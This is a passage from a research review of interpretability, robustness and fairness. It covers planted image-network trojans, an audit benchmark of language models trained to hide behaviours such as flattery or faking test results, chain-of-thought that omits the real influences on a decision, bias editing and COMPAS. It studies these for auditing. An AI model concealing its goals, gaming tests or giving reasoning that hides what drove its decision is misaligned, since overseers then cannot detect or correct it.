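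Shi and colleagues judge that controlled examples connect overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. The link to interpretability is even less certain, and Elimadi lists as an open question whether reduced overlap makes real adversarially trained networks meaningfully easier to interpret.

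## Do explanations reveal a model's weak points, and are they stable themselves?

Explanations could also make a model more robust indirectly, by showing people which inputs it gets wrong so that they can fix it. Ordinary tests reveal only the failures that occur in the test data. People often argue that interpretability tools can help find the rest, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that these tools have uncovered comparatively few unknown bugs. They say this is partly because most tools explain how a model handles inputs already collected.

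### Planted flaws in image networks

To measure how well the tools work, Casper and colleagues planted 12 flaws, known as trojans, in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong answer when a trigger is present. They created each one by altering or relabelling at most about 1 in 1,500 training images.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
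|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An everyday object in the photograph | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would not show what was wrong.

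The researchers first gave 16 feature attribution methods an easy task. They used images that already contained a patch and measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including gradient maps and LIME, did modestly better than it on average.

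Feature synthesis tools generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer, and a person then looks for a common theme. The tools don't need an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones with 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. People shown the best tool's pictures were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Those shown pictures from all nine tools did slightly better, but not significantly. No tool worked for the style triggers. The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks. Pictures of what individual internal neurons respond to were less useful than pictures of what the output responds to.

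Even 49% probably overstates how often a developer would find an unknown flaw, because the right answer was always among the eight options and a developer has no such list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that produced better tools. One entry beat the earlier record, and two of the five identified all four object triggers that the organisers had kept secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both of these entries relied on comparing the flawed network with a clean one, which an auditor rarely has. The same difficulty arose with the hospital tags on X-rays. The new tools still could not identify the style triggers.

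One of the new tools from 2023 also exposed flaws that nobody had planted. It makes artificial patches that fool a network, then searches about 265,000 real image fragments for those that produce similar internal activity. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton, and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make the network classify it as a tricycle. A test set without such combinations would miss both errors. The tool worked best for pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles or other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 fragments succeeded on at least half the images.

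### Hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

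With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts that departed from normal chat, without looking inside the target model. For example, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs with a tool that gave the target raw text to continue, and in 51.6% with one that supplied the first words of the target's answer.

Tools that read or alter internal activity helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had received the same concealment training but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. When the concealment training was stronger, the tools lowered success by 3.5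 to 3.8 points, whichever way the model had learned its behaviour.

One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a layer's activity into a list of features. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, because features related to governance and regulation led the investigator to ask about AI policy. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

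Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

This suggests that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. It is a small model, well behind the best available in late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools. They also cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective, though this result alone does not show how much the internal tools contributed.

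### Predicting failures from familiar data

Small, controlled experiments give clearer evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal what ordinary tests miss. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained many small networks, similar in design to language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two different rules. Under the first, a string qualifies if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the second, the parentheses must also nest properly. "(())" satisfies both rules, "(((" satisfies neither, and "))((" satisfies only the first.

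All the networks scored perfectly on new strings of the familiar kind, where the rules agree, but they differed from one another on strings where the rules disagree. Their internal representations of the familiar strings predicted which rule each network would follow, even when the network did not use the structure of those representations to carry out the rule. An internal property can therefore be a good warning sign without explaining how the network works.

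*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Two measures of how a network internally arranges images of the same object predicted its performance on unfamiliar data more reliably than its accuracy on familiar data did. These measures can help a developer choose between networks, but they don't identify the images on which the chosen network will fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls this kind of prediction promising but describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

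### Explanations that change when the answer does not

People who use explanations to look for a model's weak points also need those explanations to be stable. If a doctor uses the highlighted part of a scan to choose where to take a biopsy, the explanation for an almost identical scan should not highlight a different place.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. They first added a little random noise to every pixel. The network's answers did not change, but for each method, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The unchanged answers are consistent with *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, which notes that changing a network's answer usually takes very strong random noise.

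The effect of random noise looks less dramatic than the 30% figure suggests, because the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. In a photograph of a truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Deliberate changes also affected explanations that list influential training images. After such a change to a photograph of a rose or sunflower, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

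Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the map an explanation method produces. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map matched that of a cat photograph. In another case, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the network's classification never changed. Fairwashing requires control over the model or its explanation, but this attack changes only the input, so anyone who supplies an image could carry it out.

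### Why small changes can have large effects

A gradient measures steepness, which can change quickly even where the output hardly moves. Take the function f(x) = 25x², whose gradient is 50x.

| x | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

Between x = 0 and x = 0.02, the output of f rises by only 0.01, but its gradient goes from 0 to 1. Under a gradient explanation, x would be irrelevant at the first point and important at the second. A straight line with a gradient of 0.5 also rises by 0.01 over this distance, but its gradient stays the same. The explanation of f is unstable because f curves. Its second derivative, the rate at which its gradient changes with x, is 50.

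For a model with many inputs, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. A small change δ in the inputs changes the gradient by approximately Hδ. Ghorbani and colleagues show that many inputs make the problem worse, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for smooth networks. The gradient's direction determines the relative importance of the pixels. Between two inputs with the same output, this direction can change by at most the greatest curvature in the area multiplied by the length of the shortest path between them that keeps the output constant. If the surface of equal outputs is sharply curved, two very similar images can have very different maps.

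Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the maps wrong. In the example, 0 and 1 are both correct gradients, each for its own value of x. The instability comes from the network, so an explanation that never changed would describe the network inaccurately.

### Smoothing and its price

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative called β-smoothing. Many networks contain ReLUs, functions that turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, however small the step. To compute the explanation, β-smoothing replaces each ReLU with the rounded curve

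(1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)).

With β = 1, moving from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the curve's gradient by only 0.005, compared with 1 for the ReLU.

In the experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but SmoothGrad and β-smoothing explanations were still much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, while β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass.

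The more important drawback is that a smoothed explanation describes a smoother function than the one that makes the decision. Near zero, the rounded curve has a gradient of about 0.5, whereas the ReLU's is either 0 or 1. This may not matter to a doctor who wants to know which region of a scan is important, but a developer looking for weak points might miss the abrupt changes that an attacker could exploit.

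Smoothing also helps only where the gradient jumps or fluctuates. The gradient of 25x² is 50x, and averaging it evenly around any point gives 50x again, so SmoothGrad would not make that explanation more stable.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

An analyst's choices can also change an explanation while the input stays the same. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that changing how distance between data points is measured can change the explanation, even when performance stays similar. With sparse autoencoders, just repeating the training can change the result.

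Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted how many features had a close match in another run. Only 30% of features had a match for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

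Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept such as AI regulation therefore cannot conclude that the model does not represent it, because another training run might produce one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

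More recent work makes the instability less worrying. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and preserve its predictions. Individual unstable features have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them can still capture the same underlying structure in every run, even though the individual features differ.

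*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that stability depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at a time. About 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. With the limit at 64, six statistics from a single training run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. An auditor could use such statistics to decide which features to trust without training several autoencoders, though a single run would still not show which features were missing.

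### Unequal robustness between groups

A model can be easier to fool on some people's data than on others'. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) reports that when networks guessed a person's age group from a photograph, smaller changes to the image tended to be enough to alter the answer if the person was Black. Adversarial training can widen differences of this kind. On CIFAR-10, according to *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), it raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. The evidence about people is more mixed. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports that on census data, adversarial training prevented most of the growth in the demographic parity gap that attacks would otherwise have caused. It left the gap between men and women on unaltered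 data almost unchanged, at just over 18 percentage points, although the paper cites earlier work in which it worsened a different fairness measure on the same dataset. Adding a limit on the gap during training roughly halved the gap, but high-earning women then became more likely than high-earning men to receive a correct prediction, reversing the earlier pattern. The researchers found all these differences by attacking the models and comparing the results for each group or class, without help from explanations.

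## Can looking inside a language model find bias that its stated reasoning leaves out?

Employers and hospitals have begun using language models to read applications and patient records. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and an auditor might hope to find bias by reading it. To test whether this works, researchers change an applicant's race or sex, then check whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions race or sex.

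### What the reasoning leaves out

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, gave five small open models questions from BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions designed to expose 11 kinds of social bias. A question like those in BBQ might describe two people of different races going to a restaurant that blows up, and the model has to name the culprit or answer that there isn't enough information. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each passage of the models' reasoning as biased or unbiased. Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was always below 0.6, so either one accounted for at most about a third of the variation in the other.

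That figure probably understates the link. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and Llama's labels will also contain errors. When the researchers gave the models unbiased reasoning, the answers improved, which suggests that the reasoning influences the answer even if it doesn't record every other influence.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a cleaner test on seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used language models to suggest details that might affect decisions, write each application with and without a detail, and check whether the stated reasoning included that detail as a justification. They called a detail an "unverbalized bias" if it shifted decisions significantly but the reasoning included it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases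 where the decision flipped.

Every model had at least one such bias across 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The method also found effects that few auditors would think to test for. One model preferred Spanish speakers for a software job that didn't ask for Spanish, and two preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

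Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the religion changed.

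GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related detail in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. But mentioning a detail doesn't prove that the model disregarded it. In loan decisions, Grok described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers' check tended to count such remarks as disclosure, so the results left out any influence behind them. QwQ-32B, which had extra training in reasoning, was no more open about loan decisions than a comparable model without that training.

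Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic effect, which may be legitimate. The altered applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although an automated check removed 42% of the candidate details for this and similar reasons.

### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring in more depth. They took 111 information technology résumés and changed only the names and pronouns to signal that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. Eight models released in 2024 and 2025 then decided whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles.

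When the prompt contained little else, the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less in the open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the largest gap in the main results was 12. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

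The cause of the gaps is unclear. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, but the reasoning never mentioned that identity. One résumé described about 20 years of military IT work. The model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but when he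 was named Todd Baker, it rejected him for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

Karvonen and Marks found these gaps by comparing the models' decisions on two versions of a résumé, which any auditor could do without looking inside the models. They looked inside mainly to remove the gaps.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers describe. Karvonen and Marks used this to edit four open models in four steps:

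1. They ran the model on short, made-up texts about people of each group and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They rescaled it so that numbers which always vary a lot would not dominate, and set its length to 1.
3. They measured where each group's average fell along this direction and took the midpoint.
4. For each new applicant, they moved the activations along the direction to the midpoint and left everything at right angles to it unchanged.

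Suppose the group averages along the race direction are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. If the first of two activations measures position along that direction, an applicant at (3.4, 7) moves to (2, 7), and so does one at (0.5, 7). In symbols, the edit replaces the activations v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every word.

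Setting the position to 0 is a cruder edit, because 0 is an unusual value when the groups average 3 and 1. In early trials, this edit damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The midpoint edit can also do harm if the race direction overlaps with useful information. For example, if the model stored years of experience partly along the same direction, moving an applicant to the midpoint would also change their apparent experience.

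The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this gap using a direction derived from names, which is good evidence that race caused it, although colleges signal more than race.

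The table shows two side effects. The general knowledge test is MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

| Model | General knowledge score, before and after | Share of candidates accepted with realistic details, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
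| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured half of the candidates would lift the average by only 6 points, and it rose by 13.5. The edited model must have accepted more candidates from both groups. It treated the groups more equally, but an employer would have to check again how strictly it screens candidates before using it.

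The method also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer has if it runs an open model. An employer that pays for GPT or Claude over the internet would need the developer to make the edit. The experiments covered only two racial groups, two genders and one occupation, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

### Where editing works less well

Medicine is a harder test because race can be statistically related to a diagnosis. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma 2 models to find the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge note belonged to a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

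Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models assessed 500 patients for the risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' reasoning mentioned race as a factor. These figures exaggerate the influence of race in normal use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers this produced. The results still show that the association can change a model's judgement without appearing in its explanation.

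Removing the bias was less successful. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and turning off the race feature reduced it to 46%. But when the models had to judge a patient's risk of a condition from clinical notes, or decide whether to give pain relief, turning off every race-related feature barely changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial difference in four of five such tasks and over-corrected in the fifth.

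Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases a model's information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical information. A feature for a disease may carry information about race, much as a postcode can, and turning that feature off would also remove information the doctor needs. Sparse-autoencoder features are also unstable, as described earlier, which adds to the difficulty. The midpoint edit may have worked better because it acts on a whole direction in every layer, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

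Deleting everything a model represents about race or gender could also harm legitimate uses, such as recognising minority names in a translation. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether stereotypes about occupations could be removed from Gemma 2 9B without weakening its ability to match names to groups. Turning off the features that most influenced its answers about names and gender made its pairing of jobs with genders 6.1% less skewed and slightly raised its accuracy on names. For race, the same approach reduced the skew by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%.

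The same approach made answers about education 75.5% more skewed relative to US labour statistics, because the model began assigning a bachelor's degree to jobs regardless of what they required. Choosing features merely because they were active when a group was mentioned reduced this skew by about 31%. Racial stereotyping fell for developers and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters, so an average improvement could leave some groups of applicants worse off.

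Shan and Mueller measured skew in race and gender against an even split. That is a reasonable test of word associations, but a model that splits each occupation evenly between groups could still discriminate between two real applicants.

### Is an internal difference unfair if it never affects a decision?

An internal test can also find differences where decisions show none. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for competence in three small open models from 2024 by subtracting the average activations for novices' statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from those for experts' statements. They used an applicant's position along this direction as a competence score.

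When the models read Karvonen and Marks's résumés, these scores differed by race and gender, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. The direction could still influence decisions, since pushing activations towards the novice end reduced Gemma 2 9B's hiring rate from 78% to 53%. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3 8B. Its rejected candidates often had higher scores than its accepted ones, so the score may not capture what that model relied on. The experiment used only 111 résumés, so it could also have missed a small gap in hiring.

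Fuentes and Mueller count any effect of race, gender or income on the model's internal estimate of competence as bias. If such an effect never changed a decision under any prompt, it would seem to wrong no one. Demographic parity, error rates and disparate treatment all concern how people are treated, which the effect would not change. Merely representing race is even less objectionable, since a model may need to recognise a group to help an auditor look for discrimination.

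Nobody can test every prompt, though, and an internal difference that doesn't change decisions in one setting may change them in another. Suppose a model internally scores two applicants with the same résumé 8 and 7. If it recommends everyone above 5, both get an interview. If the employer asks for only the strongest candidates and the threshold rises to 7.5, only the first does. This could explain why gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks asked for the top 10%, although nobody has shown that it does. An internal difference is therefore a good reason to test more demanding settings, but it is not enough to show that a model discriminates.

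Looking inside a model would be more useful if it predicted which models will discriminate. Karvonen and Marks made a preliminary attempt at this, using sparse autoencoders on models that seemed fair in simple tests. When more of a model's influential features related to race or gender, the model tended to show larger gaps between groups later. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

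### Asking a blinded copy

A company without access to a model's activations could instead hide race and gender from the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with asking the model to ignore them. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that mentioned neither.

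The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the blind ones, measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A change of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a change of 3.85 would raise it to 98%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

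The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. But they also moved individual answers further from the blind ones, and of the three instructions, asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Not every shift changes a decision, since a model that is almost certain of "yes" can move a long way on this scale and still answer "yes".

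The researchers then let each model send a rewritten question to a fresh copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this option in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in 78% of its rewritten questions, and GPT-4.1 in 33%. When the researchers supplied the answer to a properly blinded question, both models usually adopted it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

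An employer who can properly remove race and gender from an application could do so before giving it to the model, and would not need a second copy of the model. The copy is more useful in a conversation where the user has already revealed this information. Using a copy also leaves a readable record of its prompt and whether the model overrode its answer, which is more reliable evidence than a chain of thought.

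Blinding fails when other details reveal a person's ethnicity or gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that languages helped them infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those with cues associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking for a rationale didn't reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in some models. The midpoint edit has a clear advantage here because it also reduced the gap between colleges. Neither blinding nor the midpoint edit would help where a model needs to know a person's sex to correct an error in the records, as in the earlier example of understated incomes.

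### Newer models and other decisions

Most of this evidence on models' internals comes from open models released in 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the midpoint edit on the strongest models of late 2026. Some results on models' decisions are more recent. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people.

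GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The other four showed no significant racial gap, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gender gap either. These results are encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used one short prompt that didn't describe company culture, and they switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair in simple tests.

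The direction of bias can depend on the question as well. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the difference came from wording, because the researchers had used terms such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When they used identical descriptions on a smaller sample, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that used one model to choose candidates and suggest their pay could favour women in the first decision and men in the second.

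## Does requiring an interpretable model make recidivism prediction less accurate or less fair?

Auditing a black box is difficult even with access to its internal workings. A court could avoid the problem by using a model that a judge can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. The usual objection is that simple models predict less well. Predicting recidivism, or reoffending, is one of the best-studied tests of that objection, partly because journalists published thousands of real risk scores along with the defendants' later criminal records.

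### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the full formula secret. American courts use the scores in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentencing. In 2016, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. The best-known finding, recounted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), was that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk for both races.

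Both sides could be right, because of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates described earlier. A larger share of the Black defendants had a recorded reoffence, and the table uses two made-up groups of 100 defendants to show how much such a difference can affect error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffends | 36 | 18 |
| High risk, does not reoffend | 24 | 12 |
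| Low risk, reoffends | 8 | 14 |
| Low risk, does not reoffend | 32 | 56 |

The ratings are calibrated because in both groups, 60% of defendants rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend. But 44% of group A reoffends, compared with 32% of group B, so the tool has to rate more of group A as high risk. As a result, it wrongly rates 43% of group A's non-reoffenders as high risk (24 of 56), compared with 18% of group B's (12 of 68). It also wrongly rates 44% of group B's reoffenders as low risk, compared with 18% of group A's.

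A model can produce this pattern without using race. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

### What secrecy hid

ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. It based this claim on a regression fitted to the scores, which is a kind of surrogate model. The regression assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Northpointe's documentation describes the effect of age in COMPAS the same way.

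Rudin and colleagues checked this without the formula. A defendant whose current arrest is their first, and who has no other risk factors, should have the lowest possible score for their age. If each extra year of age had the same effect, these lowest scores would fall along a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, each year lowered the unrounded score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Age is correlated with race in these data, so a regression that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute part of it to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, the researchers concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

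Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, having applied causal methods to ProPublica's data and concluded that race does cause higher scores. However, the public data contain none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use that go into the score, so both conclusions depend on assumptions about the missing answers. Only someone with the formula and the full questionnaires could settle the matter. This supports Rudin and colleagues' main point that, because the COMPAS formula is secret, researchers argued about what it does instead of whether it should do that.

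Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of entering each one wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

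In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant argued that using COMPAS, whose formula is secret, at his sentencing violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, provided that the score did not determine the sentence.

### A rule list that matches COMPAS

Rudin's empirical claim is that simple models lose little or no accuracy on data like these, where each feature is a meaningful fact such as age or the number of past offences. She reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than the following list, which a program called CORELS learned from the Florida data:

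1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

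With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. There are a huge number of possible lists, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. It proved in under a minute that no other list did better on this measure.

The list uses age and sex explicitly. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. It also predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with three. A defence lawyer could read the list in a minute and challenge either result, and a court that objected to using sex could ask for a version without it. The list doesn't mention race, but age and criminal history can act as proxies for it, so differences in error rates between racial groups are likely to remain.

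Matching COMPAS is a low standard. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at about 65% and cite Dressel and Farid (2018), who found that people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well. A stricter test compares simple models with the best black boxes researchers can build from the same data.

### Simple models against the best black boxes

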